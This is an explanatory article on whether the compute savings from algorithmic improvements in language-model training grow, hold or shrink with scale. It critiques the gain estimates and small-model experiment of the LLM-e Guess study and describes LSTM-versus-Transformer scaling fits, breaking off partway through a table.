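# How the gains from algorithmic improvements change with model size and compute

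## What it means for a gain to grow, hold or shrink with scale

Developers can improve AI models by using more computation for training or by finding methods that achieve more with the same computation. Researchers call the second approach algorithmic progress. It includes new network designs, new optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training), better selection of training text, and better rules for dividing computation between a larger model and more data. Researchers usually measure such a method by a multiplier. A method with a multiplier of 2 reaches the same performance with half the computation.

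Small models take little compute to train, so developers tend to test a method on them before using it in runs thousands or millions of times larger. At the larger scale, the multiplier measured in the small test may stay the same, rise, or fall. If it falls below 1, the method wastes compute. Researchers disagree about which outcome is typical. Most of the evidence concerns the pre-training of language models, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents.

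### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run performs, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a language model with N parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) trained on D tokens (words or fragments of words), compute C is roughly 6 × N × D, because each token takes about six operations per parameter. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

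Commercially important training runs are far larger than the runs researchers use to compare methods. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a policy plan that puts large training runs at present at 10²⁶ FLOP. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), Chen, Vegesna and colleagues checked their predictions on runs of up to 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 80,000 times less.

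Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 per cent on the right token, and a loss of 2.5 to about 8 per cent.

As compute grows, loss falls along a smooth curve, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that curve. The common form is

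L = E + A × C^(−a)

where L is the loss, A is a coefficient and a is the scaling exponent. A larger exponent means that loss falls faster as compute grows. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute removes, because nobody can predict with certainty how a sentence will go on. Its value depends on the text. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used 1.9 for their collection of web pages, and the fits by other teams that they list run from about 1.7 to 2.0.

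The exponents are small. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.093 for a modern Transformer, the network design behind current language models, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19 per cent of the loss that remains above the floor E. Because reducing the loss noticeably takes such large increases, the literature describes compute in "orders of magnitude", and a small vertical difference between two curves can correspond to a large difference in compute.

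### The gain

Suppose a new method reaches some loss with compute C_new, and the older method, the baseline, needs C_old to reach the same loss. The compute-equivalent gain, or gain for short, is

g = C_old / C_new

If the old method needs 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one needs 10²⁰, the gain is 3. A gain below 1 means the new method needs more compute than the old one, so it is harmful at that scale.

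Researchers compare compute at equal loss because a difference in loss is hard to interpret by itself. The flatter the old method's curve, the more compute it needs to match a given drop in loss. For example, if a new method lowers the coefficient A by 10 per cent and changes nothing else, the old method would need about 3.1 times the compute to catch up with an exponent of 0.093. It would need only about 1.9 times with an exponent of one sixth, the value Liu and Gore (2026) derive for well-balanced models in *Neural Scaling Universality*.

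Many forecasts multiply the amount of physical compute by a single gain and call the product "effective compute". This works only if the gain is the same at every scale. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses this method, which according to its documentation does not capture how improvements vary across scales of computation.

### Near-linear, super-linear and sub-linear improvements

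To let the gain vary, write the old method's compute as a power of the new method's:

C_old = K × C_new^p

Here K is a constant that sets the level and p says how fast the old method's needs rise. Dividing both sides by C_new gives the gain as a function of the new method's budget:

g = K × C_new^(p − 1)

If p equals 1, the gain is K at every scale. An improvement with p close to 1 is near-linear, meaning ten times more compute under the new method corresponds to about ten times more under the old. The gain grows with compute if p is above 1 (a super-linear improvement) and shrinks if p is below 1 (a sub-linear one).

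The value of p follows from the two scaling laws. Let both methods obey power laws with the same irreducible loss E, the old one with coefficient A_old and exponent a_old, the new one with A_new and a_new. At equal loss the parts above the floor must match:

A_old × C_old^(−a_old) = A_new × C_new^(−a_new)

Solving for C_old gives

C_old = (A_old / A_new)^(1 / a_old) × C_new^(a_new / a_old)

so p is the new exponent divided by the old one, and K is the ratio of the coefficients raised to the power 1 / a_old. When the exponents are equal, p is 1 and a better coefficient gives the same gain at every loss, a result that *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) also uses. When the coefficients are equal and the exponent is k times larger, K is 1 and the old method needs C^k, as *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) derives;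 a doubled exponent means that the old method needs the square of the new method's compute.

On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, a constant gain shifts the whole line in parallel, while a gain that grows or shrinks with scale changes its slope. Epoch AI explains the distinction this way in its newsletter. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the same picture to show that its estimate of progress assumes only shifts and so leaves out changes in slope.

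The gain can grow with scale even when the slopes differ only slightly. With an old exponent of 0.090 and a new one of 0.108, each tenfold increase in compute removes 19 per cent of the remaining loss under the old method and 22 per cent under the new one. These exponents give p = 1.2, so the gain rises by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6, for every tenfold increase in the new method's compute. The table covers several such methods from 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards.

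| p | Gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP | Gain at 10²¹ | Gain at 10²⁴ | Where the gain passes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.13 | about 3 × 10¹⁹, falling |
| 1.0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | never |
| 1.05 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | not in this range |
| 1.2 | 2 | 8 | 32 | not in this range |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | about 3 × 10¹⁹, rising |

The method in the last row doubles the compute needed for training at 10¹⁸ FLOP but halves it at 10²¹ FLOP. Its gain passes 1 at about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The scale at which a gain passes 1, in either direction, is called the crossover. A developer who tested only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would reject this method and keep the one in the first row, which is harmful from about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP onwards.

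The row for p = 1.05 shows that whether "near-linear" is a fair description depends on the range as well as on p. The gain grows by 12 per cent over one factor of ten, which many experiments could not detect, but it doubles over six factors of ten. Two recent sets of measurements fit a p of about this size. Chen and colleagues report a 1.8-fold gain at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP for a model that grows deeper during training, and they project 2.7-fold at 10²⁵, which implies a p of about 1.05. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* reports gains of 1.17, 1.13, 1.29 and 1.22 for a new network design at four sizes, while training compute rises about 175-fold. Those gains look flat, but they vary enough that a p of 1.05 could go unnoticed. By comparison, the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for the Transformer and the older LSTM network imply a p of about 1.4.

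### At whose compute?

"The gain at 10²¹ FLOP" can mean a comparison of a new-method run of 10²¹ FLOP with the compute the old method would need to match it, or of an old-method run of 10²¹ FLOP with the smaller amount the new method would need. Both comparisons give the same gain when p is 1, but otherwise they differ because the two runs that reach the same loss use different amounts of compute.

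Written in terms of the old budget, the gain is

g = K^(1/p) × C_old^(1 − 1/p)

For p = 1.2 the power is one sixth, so the gain rises about 1.5-fold per tenfold increase in the old method's compute, compared with 1.6-fold per tenfold increase in the new method's. The method in the table that starts with a gain of 2 at a new budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP has a gain of 32 at a new budget of 10²⁴. At an old budget of 10²⁴ its gain is only about 18, because the matching new run uses much less than 10²⁴ FLOP and the gain is smaller at smaller budgets.

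Gundlach and colleagues express the gain f(C) as a function of the old method's compute C, so training with the new method on C / f(C) must match training with the old method on C. Chen and colleagues define the gain at a given loss and also use the old method's budget when they need a compute axis. Forethought illustrates scale dependence with a method whose gain is 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000 at 10²⁵, but doesn't specify which method's compute these FLOP figures measure. The value of p is about 1.27 if they measure the new method's compute and about 1.37 if they measure the old method's, a difference that matters when extrapolating over many factors of ten.

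Both indexes are valid, and the choice depends on the question. The new budget is the right index for estimating how much compute a planned large run would have needed with older methods, and the old budget is the right one for estimating how little compute a rival would now need to reproduce an existing model. The crossover is the same under both, because the two budgets are equal when the gain is 1.

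### When a single p is not enough

The formula for p assumes that both methods have the same irreducible loss. If the fitted values differ, the gain no longer follows a power law. Suppose the irreducible loss is 2.0 for the old method and 1.9 for the new one. As the target loss approaches 2.0, the compute that the old method needs grows without limit. Below 2.0, the old method can't reach the target with any amount of compute, so the gain is undefined.

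In principle the floor depends only on the text, but a model that sees less of the text has a harder prediction problem and so may have a higher floor. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* reports a possible example. Its comparison models with sliding-window attention, in which most layers attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, had a higher fitted floor than the new design and performed worse relative to it as scale increased.

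Leaving the floor out of the fit causes a different error. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* shows that fitting a plain power law to the total loss gives an apparent exponent equal to the true one multiplied by (1 − E / L). At a loss L of 3.0 with a floor E of 1.9, a true exponent of 0.09 appears as 0.033. The error does not cancel when the analyst divides the new method's exponent by the old one's to get p. If the new method has the lower loss, it is closer to the floor, so its exponent is understated more and the estimate of p is too low. For example, if the old method's loss is 3.0 and the new method's is 2.9, a true p of 1.2 comes out as about 1.13.

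The slope of a gain against scale can also change for reasons unrelated to the floor. For example, Gundlach and colleagues derive that the gain from changing how developers divide compute between parameters and data first shrinks and then grows with scale. In such cases p describes only the local slope, and a value measured between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ FLOP is weak evidence about the slope at 10²⁴ FLOP.

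### Growth in model size, in data and in compute

"Scale" can mean a larger model, more training data or more compute, and one method can give different answers for each. A more detailed scaling law separates the first two:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The first fraction is the loss from a model that is too small, and the second is the loss from too little data. Gundlach and colleagues take their values from the widely used 2022 Chinchilla study: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

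The same method can have a gain that holds, grows or shrinks with scale, depending on what is varied and how the gain is measured. Suppose a method makes each parameter as effective as two without using extra compute. If developers always divide their compute optimally between parameters and data, the gain is exactly 2 at every scale, so p is 1. If the model is instead held at one billion parameters, and the gain is measured as how much more data the old method needs to match the new one, the gain grows from 1.7 times at 20 billion tokens to 6.8 times at one trillion. Beyond about 23 trillion tokens, no amount of data is enough, because the old model is too small to match the new one. If the data is held at 20 billion tokens while the model grows from one billion to 100 billion parameters, the same measure shrinks from 1.7 times to 1.1, because model size has almost stopped affecting performance.

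This problem arises in research on looped transformers, which pass the text through the same block of layers several times. Chen and colleagues describe one earlier study in which looped models reached a lower loss than ordinary ones with equal parameters and data. But each extra pass uses compute, and the study did not establish an advantage when model size and data could be adjusted to fit a compute budget. Another study allowed that adjustment and found that more looping made performance strictly worse at equal depth. Chen and colleagues found that looping can help under either comparison with a good choice of loop count and block sizes. When they trained on a fixed pool of 100 million tokens, repeated ten times, the best number of loops rose with compute.

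A comparison of training costs should have each method make the best use of its compute. A test at equal model size can still be informative, but drawing a conclusion about compute from its result requires further argument.

### Josephson's distinction and the three views

Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, introduced the terms "near-linear" and "super-linear" to this debate in a newsletter article, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). He divides improvements into compute-independent ones, whose benefits already appear at small scale, and compute-dependent ones, whose benefits appear only with a lot of compute. Of the compute-dependent improvements, he writes that "some show near-linear scaling while others exhibit strongly super-linear improvements with scale".

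Josephson does not define the two terms, and the definitions above are one precise reading of them. On another reading, the gain itself grows in proportion to compute. In that case p would equal 2, and the gain would rise a thousandfold between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOP. That is hard to reconcile with the 10- to 50-fold gain he gives for the Transformer, his most important case.

As interpreted here, his two distinctions are separate. A method's gain at small scale determines whether it is compute-dependent, and p determines whether it is super-linear. The gains of the two methods with p = 1.2 in the table grow at the same rate, but the method whose gain starts at 2 would count as compute-independent and the one whose gain starts at 0.5 as compute-dependent.

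There are three competing views of how gains usually change with scale. Josephson concludes from a literature review and small experiments that the largest gains come from methods that need a lot of compute to be effective. Liu and Gore propose that general properties of current language models fix the exponents in scaling laws, so new methods change only the coefficients and their gains carry over to larger scales almost unchanged. A third view is that gains shrink as compute grows. For example, Forethought cites a claim that filtering the training data helps small runs, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

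## The claim that the largest improvements need large compute

Josephson's conclusion that the largest gains need a lot of compute comes from *LLM-e Guess* (Foley, Guo et al., 2025), a study he wrote with four colleagues at the University of Chicago. They asked whether language models could keep improving without more compute. They chose seven well-known methods, estimated a gain for each from published results, and trained small models to check part of their classification.

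Foley and colleagues sort methods into compute-independent and compute-dependent ones by comparing each method with its predecessor at low and at high compute. A compute-independent method must give similar gains at both levels, and a compute-dependent one must give large gains at high compute. They give no general figure for where high compute begins, and their rule has no category for a gain that starts large and then shrinks. Under Josephson's own wording, by contrast, a compute-independent gain can grow with scale.

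The study leaves out what the researchers call "compute-unlocking" methods, such as low-precision arithmetic and software for spreading a run over many chips, which let developers use more hardware. It also leaves out methods that improve a model only after training.

### The seven methods and their estimated gains

Most of the seven methods change some part of the Transformer, which processes text through self-attention. For each token, it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens before it and mixes in their values according to how well each key matches the query. Several of these comparisons, called heads, run in parallel. Feed-forward layers then process each token separately.

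| Method | What it changes | Estimated gain | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Replaces token-by-token reading with self-attention | 20–50 | dependent |
| Mixture of experts | Sends each token through a few of many subnetworks | 7–11 | dependent |
| Sparse attention | Compares each token with only some earlier tokens | 4.8–7 | dependent |
| Multi-query attention | Makes all heads share one set of keys and values | about 1 in training | dependent |
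| FlashAttention | Computes the same attention in blocks that fit in a chip's fast memory | 2–4 | independent |
| Rotary position embedding (RoPE) | Encodes a token's position by rotating its vectors | 1.7 | independent |
| Layer normalization (LayerNorm) | Rescales each token's features to a standard mean and variance | 1.67 | independent |

The ranges for the Transformer and sparse attention come from the later version of the paper. The first version, dated March 2025, had 10–50 for the Transformer and 4.84 for sparse attention.

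Most of these estimates come from a single comparison at one scale, which can indicate how large a gain was but not whether it grew with scale. The researchers judged whether a method was compute-dependent partly by which models used it. Josephson explains that they took a method's use in only the largest models as a sign of compute-dependence. But large models cost the most to run, so developers have more reason to adopt a cost-saving method there, even if it saves the same fraction at every size.

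### How the Transformer's figure came about

The Transformer's estimate matters most because it is the largest. It comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the design, which compared it with older systems on translation from English into German and French. The scores are in BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine translation matches human ones, where higher is better. The systems that matter for the estimate are these:

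| System | German BLEU | German training FLOP | French BLEU | French training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvS2S, single model | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| LSTM with mixture of experts | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

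Foley and colleagues get the lower end of their range, 23, by dividing 7.7 × 10¹⁹ by 3.3 × 10¹⁸, and the upper end, 52, by dividing 1.2 × 10²¹ by 2.3 × 10¹⁹. The larger number in each division is the compute of the ConvS2S ensemble, a group of separately trained convolutional networks that translate together. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017), which introduced ConvS2S, used eight networks, and the ensemble's compute in the table is eight times that of the single model. Training eight similar networks raised the German score by only 1.2 points. A developer with eight times the compute could have trained a larger single network instead, so the ensemble's compute is a poor guide to how much the older design needed.

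Among the older single models, the LSTM with a mixture of experts had the best scores. The base Transformer beat it on German with about a sixth of the compute, and the big Transformer beat it on French with about a fifth. A fivefold or sixfold gain is therefore the better-supported figure, but it is a lower bound because the Transformers also scored higher. The table does not show how much more compute the older model would have needed to match them, so the gain at equal quality could be 20-fold or more.

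At the lower end, Foley and colleagues describe 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP as the compute used by the best older system for French, but the table lists it for German. This matters because the base Transformer scored lower on French than every older system in the comparison. At the upper end, the original paper's table gives the big Transformer a score of 41.8 on French, but its text gives 41.0, which is slightly below the ensemble's score.

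The FLOP figures are estimates too. The Transformer's developers calculated them by multiplying training time by the number of chips and an assumed speed for each type of chip. This method would overstate the number of operations used by a design that left its chips idle part of the time.

These comparisons can't establish that the gain grows with scale. Foley and colleagues support that claim by citing Droppo and Elibol, who found in 2021 that LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers for small speech models. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for LSTMs and Transformers on text are more relevant evidence for the claim than any ratio in the translation table.

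### The estimates for sparse attention and the smaller improvements

In ordinary self-attention, each token attends to all the tokens before it, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers* (2019) reduced this by limiting each token to a number of positions that grows with the square root of the length. In the version for text, a token attends to its own block and a few positions in each earlier block that summarise the block's contents. Information from any earlier token can still reach the current one in two steps.

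The estimate of 4.84 is the product of two ratios. The first is a factor of 2, because a sparse model with 95 million parameters matched the error of Transformer-XL, an earlier design, with 277 million. The second is a factor of 2.4 in time per training step, measured against a version of the sparse model with ordinary attention, not against Transformer-XL. The estimate therefore multiplies advantages over two different models. Compared with the ordinary-attention version alone, the sparse model was 2.4 times faster and had a slightly lower error.

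Sparse attention gave a 2.4-fold speed-up in a model of only 95 million parameters, so the gain did not require a large model. It depended on long text, with a context of 12,288 positions. On images with 3,072 positions, the speed-up was only 1.4-fold, even with the faster of the two sparse patterns. Foley and colleagues recognise the role of length and argue that sequences at low compute are usually too short to benefit. That may be true of common practice, but a developer can lengthen the context without enlarging the model.

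The factor of 1.7 for RoPE looks like an error. Foley and colleagues divide the 110 million parameters of BERT, a 2018 language model, by 65 million for RoFormer, the model that introduced RoPE, because both trained for 100,000 steps and performed comparably. But according to *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024), the RoFormer test replaced BERT's position encoding with RoPE. That change should barely affect the number of parameters, so the ratio should be close to 1. The 65 million may come from the base Transformer for translation, which has that many parameters. The modified model's loss did fall faster, and it did better on three of six language tasks, but the factor of 1.7 does not measure those benefits.

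The estimate for layer normalization rests on an LSTM that converged "60% faster". The figure of 1.67 is 1 divided by 0.6, which is correct if training took 60 per cent of the original time. If training ran at 1.6 times the original speed, the gain would be 1.6. FlashAttention's factor of 2 to 4 is a speed-up of the attention calculation only, so the effect on a whole training run depends on how much of the time attention takes. The speed-up comes from moving less data through slow memory, so a strict count of operations would not show this gain.

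### Multi-query attention pays off after training

Josephson calls multi-query attention a "great example" of a compute-dependent method. Its main benefit, however, comes when a trained model generates text.

During training, the network can process all positions at once because the whole text is already available, but during generation it produces one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to reload the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens, and it often spends more time moving these numbers than calculating with them. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, kept a separate query for each head but made all heads share one set of keys and values. With eight heads, this cuts the stored data to an eighth.

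The saving can be worked out in advance. Let n be the length of the text, d the width of the network, h the number of heads and b the number of texts the chip processes together. With ordinary attention, the amount of memory access per arithmetic operation during generation is proportional to

n/d + 1/b

With multi-query attention it becomes

1/d + n/(d × h) + 1/b

The term that grows with text length shrinks by a factor of h. A developer who knows these four numbers can predict most of the effect at large scale without training a large model.

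In 2019, Shazeer tested the method on a small translation model, with 211 million parameters, and found a large benefit in generation but none in training. Generation was about 12 times faster, taking 3.8 microseconds per token instead of 46, while training took 13.0 microseconds per token instead of 13.2. The loss rose slightly, from 1.424 to 1.439, even though he widened the feed-forward layers to keep the number of parameters equal.

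Later work continued to treat multi-query attention as a trade between speed and quality. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) let small groups of heads share keys and values, and got close to the quality of ordinary attention at nearly the speed of multi-query attention. They also converted existing models to the faster designs with 5 per cent of the original training compute, so a developer can do most of the training with ordinary attention and switch to either design afterwards.

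Foley and colleagues report the same timings and estimate a gain of about 1 in training. They classify the method as compute-dependent because memory became a greater concern as models grew, and developers then widely adopted the method. Their rule requires a compute-dependent method to have a large gain at high compute, but they report no training gain above 1 at any scale. They limit the study to methods that work during training, so it doesn't cover this method's main benefit.

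### The experiment with two model sizes

For their own tests, Foley and colleagues trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The first version of the paper used one model with eight layers and a width of 512. Josephson describes it as having about 165 million parameters, but a model of that size with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has about 51 million. The later version of the paper used two models, a compact one with about 50 million parameters and a full one with about 110 million.

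Each run lasted 50,000 steps. The researchers changed one component at a time and looked for the step at which the changed model reached the baseline's loss. They could not implement a mixture of experts at this size, and they added sparse attention only in the later version. The first version therefore tested just one of the four methods it classified as compute-dependent.

| Change to the baseline | Gain, compact | Gain, full | Loss, compact | Loss, full |
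|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.799 | 3.542 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.673 | 0.931 | 3.846 | 3.535 |
| Sparse attention | 0.515 | 0.964 | 3.886 | 3.418 |
| FlashAttention | 1.063 | 1.000 | 3.794 | 3.532 |
| LayerNorm | 1.836 | 1.421 | 3.725 | 3.498 |
| RoPE | 1.870 | 1.350 | 3.725 | 3.398 |
| LayerNorm, RoPE and FlashAttention | 3.483 | 1.800 | 3.656 | 3.287 |

Foley and colleagues treat the way the gains from multi-query and sparse attention rise towards 1 as typical of compute-dependent methods. But their rule requires large gains at high compute, and neither method has a gain above 1 in either model. The experiment shows two harmful changes becoming roughly neutral, but not whether they would become beneficial with more compute.

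The methods that are supposed to give similar gains at every scale gave smaller gains in the larger model. The gain from all three together fell from 3.483 to 1.800, and the gain from each one alone also fell. All six gains in the table, in both classes of method, were closer to 1 in the larger model. A single cause that made every difference smaller, such as the fixed number of steps, could produce this pattern even if the methods did not fall into two classes.

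Measurements at two model sizes can't establish the shape of a curve, and extending the lines between them gives implausible results. If the combined gain kept falling at the same rate, it would reach 1, meaning no gain, at about 220 million parameters, and the three changes would harm any larger model. Yet developers use all three, or close variants, in much larger models. If multi-query attention kept improving at its measured rate, its training gain would be about 1.2 at 211 million parameters. Shazeer tested it at that size, though on a different task, and found slightly worse quality at nearly the same speed.

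The experiment also covers little compute. With the batch size given in the first version, the compact model took about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, and the full model would have taken about 9 × 10¹⁸. The base Transformer for translation took 3.3 × 10¹⁸. So this experiment's low level of compute is slightly higher than the level at which the researchers credit the Transformer with a gain of more than 20.

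The short context put sparse attention at a particular disadvantage. The first version's settings include a context of 512 tokens. At that length, comparing tokens with each other takes only about 8 per cent of the compact model's operations, so skipping some comparisons can save very little. A gain below 1 under these conditions is weak evidence about how sparse attention performs in larger models with long contexts.

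### Gains below 1 for models that beat the baseline

The results for the full model also appear inconsistent. Sparse attention ended with a loss of 3.418 and multi-query attention with 3.535, both lower than the baseline's 3.542. Both must therefore have reached the baseline's final loss within the same 50,000 steps, so their gains must be at least 1 unless their steps used more compute. The table gives gains of 0.964 and 0.931. Rounding can't explain the discrepancy for sparse attention, which ended with a lower loss than LayerNorm, whose gain is 1.421.

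The way the researchers counted compute may be responsible. In the first version, they multiplied the number of steps by the chip's average utilization, the share of its maximum speed that the run achieved. Utilization measures operations per second, so this product is proportional to total operations only if every step takes the same time. If a method shortens each step without changing the number of operations, utilization rises and the method appears to use more compute than it does. It is also possible that the gains were measured earlier in training. The researchers also compared models at 25,000 steps, and a model could be behind at that point and ahead at the end.

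If the losses are right and the gains are wrong, sparse attention hurt the compact model and clearly helped the full one. The method would then have passed its crossover, which would support Foley and colleagues' main claim better than the gains they report.

The fall in the combined gain is uncertain for a similar reason. The three changes together lowered the loss by 0.143 in the compact model and by 0.255 in the full one, so the reduction in loss grew while the gain nearly halved. If the gain is measured in steps alone, a gain of 3.483 means that the changed compact model reached its baseline's final loss at about step 14,400 and improved by another 0.143 over the remaining 35,600 steps. A gain of 1.800 means that the changed full model reached its baseline's final loss at about step 27,800 and improved by another 0.255 in only 22,200 steps. This is possible, but would be surprising if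 both models followed the same training schedule. The experiment is therefore also weak evidence for shrinking gains.

### DeepSeek-V3 as an example

Foley and colleagues also discuss DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model from 2024 that took 2.788 million hours to train on H800 chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performs comparably or worse, took 30.84 million hours on the more powerful H100. The researchers use the ratio, about 11, as the upper end of their range for mixture of experts. The lower end, 7, comes from the training speed-up of an earlier mixture-of-experts model, Switch Transformer.

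The comparison has several confounds, some of which the researchers point out. DeepSeek-V3 had slightly better test results and used weaker chips, so a ratio of chip-hours could understate its efficiency. But it also used a more compact form of attention and low-precision arithmetic, so mixture of experts can't account for the whole factor of 11. By the researchers' own definitions, low-precision arithmetic is a compute-unlocking method and should be left out of the estimate. Each company also prepared its own training data. Foley and colleagues also mention doubts about DeepSeek's reported figures.

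Josephson considers it significant that the most important methods in DeepSeek-V3 were compute-dependent. But a comparison between two very large models doesn't show how the same methods would have performed in small ones. The comparison is good evidence that combining better methods can save a great deal of compute, and the researchers also use it to show this.

### The "perhaps ~99%" figure and the compute needed for discovery

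Josephson contrasts gains of 10 to 50 times or more from compute-dependent methods with a combined gain of 3.5 times from compute-independent ones. Only the Transformer has an estimate of 10 to 50 times. That estimate comes from published translation results, while the 3.5 comes from his team's compact model. He also attributes "perhaps ~99%" of the historical gains to compute-dependent methods, without showing a calculation.

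One way to get about this result is to multiply the gains within each class and compare the two products. With the first version's estimates, the compute-dependent methods multiply to between 339 and 2,662 and the compute-independent ones to between 5.7 and 11.4. The larger product makes up 98 to 99.6 per cent of the sum of the two. But gains from successive methods multiply, so adding the products exaggerates the larger one's share. Two methods that each give a tenfold gain together give a hundredfold gain, which is two factors of ten, one from each method. Counted in factors of ten, the compute-dependent methods account for about three quarters of the total gain. That share covers only the seven methods in the study and depends on the doubtful estimates for the Transformer, sparse attention and RoPE.

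Josephson also concludes that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, which is a separate question from whether their gains grow with scale. The original experiments are evidence against this conclusion. The first Transformers took between 3.3 × 10¹⁸ and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. Shazeer's translation models took about two hours each on a 32-core machine, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. These small runs gave the first evidence that the methods worked, though later researchers may have needed larger runs to adapt them to current models.

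Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could improve itself, objects that researchers might extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that what leading companies call a small experiment has grown to dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, and that such mid-scale runs are probably informative enough to identify promising compute-dependent methods. A hundred H100s running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed perform about 3 × 10²¹ operations in a day, roughly a thousand times as many as it took to train the base Transformer.

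## The strongest measured case: from LSTMs to Transformers, and from Kaplan to Chinchilla

The Transformer has the largest estimated gain in Foley and colleagues' study, but that estimate comes from a few translation systems trained by different teams. Gundlach and colleagues tested the claim more directly by training LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same text and comparing how fast the loss fell as compute grew. They also calculated the gain from switching from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's way of dividing compute between model size and data. By their estimate, these two changes account for most of the gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023.

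### How the two networks use earlier text

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read, called the hidden state. The state is a list of numbers whose length does not change. At each step the network combines the old state with the current token to produce a new state. "Gates", numbers between 0 and 1, control how much of the old memory survives. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, use a common variant in which each entry of the memory follows the rule

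new memory = f × old memory + (1 − f) × new content

The network computes the gate f from the current token and the previous state. It keeps what it had stored when f is close to 1 and overwrites it when f is close to 0.

An LSTM has to fit a thousand tokens of earlier text into the same amount of memory as ten tokens. A Transformer keeps separate keys and values for every earlier token and can look up any of them directly. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained both kinds of network on the same web text with a context of 1,024 tokens. At equal size, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the Transformers did, but they fell behind on later tokens.

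The same study suggests why extra compute might be worth more in a Transformer. The loss fell as a Transformer saw more of the context, and it fell faster in larger models. But Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs and Transformers at equal numbers of parameters, so their result doesn't show how much compute a Transformer saves.

Transformers also train faster on modern chips. An LSTM can't process token 1,000 before it has finished token 999, whereas a Transformer processes all the tokens of a training text at once. The waiting leaves much of the chip idle but adds no arithmetic operations, so a comparison in FLOP doesn't capture it. The slowdown can be large. Danieli and colleagues found a way to compute all the states of an LSTM-like network in parallel, which made that computation up to 665 times faster. For developers in 2017, the Transformer's practical advantage was therefore larger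 than its gain in FLOP.

### The experiment

Gundlach and colleagues compared three designs:

- an LSTM with a single layer, based on strong practice from before the Transformer;
- a modern Transformer;
- an early Transformer, which was the modern one with four components changed back to older versions (the activation function, the normalization, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule).

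The Transformers had about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had about 1.6 million to 20.5 million. All the models were trained on 128-token sequences from C4, a collection of web pages.

The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model. The best rate depends on the model's size, so a rate that suits only small models would make the large ones look worse and flatten the curve. For each design, the researchers therefore tried eight rates at each of 11 sizes, using 5 per cent of the normal amount of data. They then fitted a formula for the best rate as a function of size and used it to set the rate in the main runs.

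They trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation. The extra data did no harm because they recorded the loss throughout training and used only the lowest loss that any model had reached at each level of compute. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 from these values and fitted a power law to the results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards.

With 40 tokens per parameter, the largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train and the largest Transformer about 2 × 10¹⁷. The LSTM slope is therefore estimated from models spanning only about a factor of ten in compute.

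Models this small also spend much of their compute on vocabulary. The researchers used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the model stores a separate list of numbers for each token in a table. In the largest LSTM, this table holds 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, leaving only about 1.2 million for processing the text. In the largest Transformer, it holds 12.9 million of 29 million. The Transformers also became deeper as they grew, while the LSTMs stayed at one layer. The researchers tried two-layer LSTMs, but these performed worse at every size and had a smaller exponent. In a much larger LSTM, the vocabulary table would hold a far smaller share of the parameters, and the loss might fall at a different rate.

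### The fitted curves

The fits have the form L = 1.9 + A × C^(−a), with these values:

| Network | Exponent a | Coefficient A | Reduction in remaining loss per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
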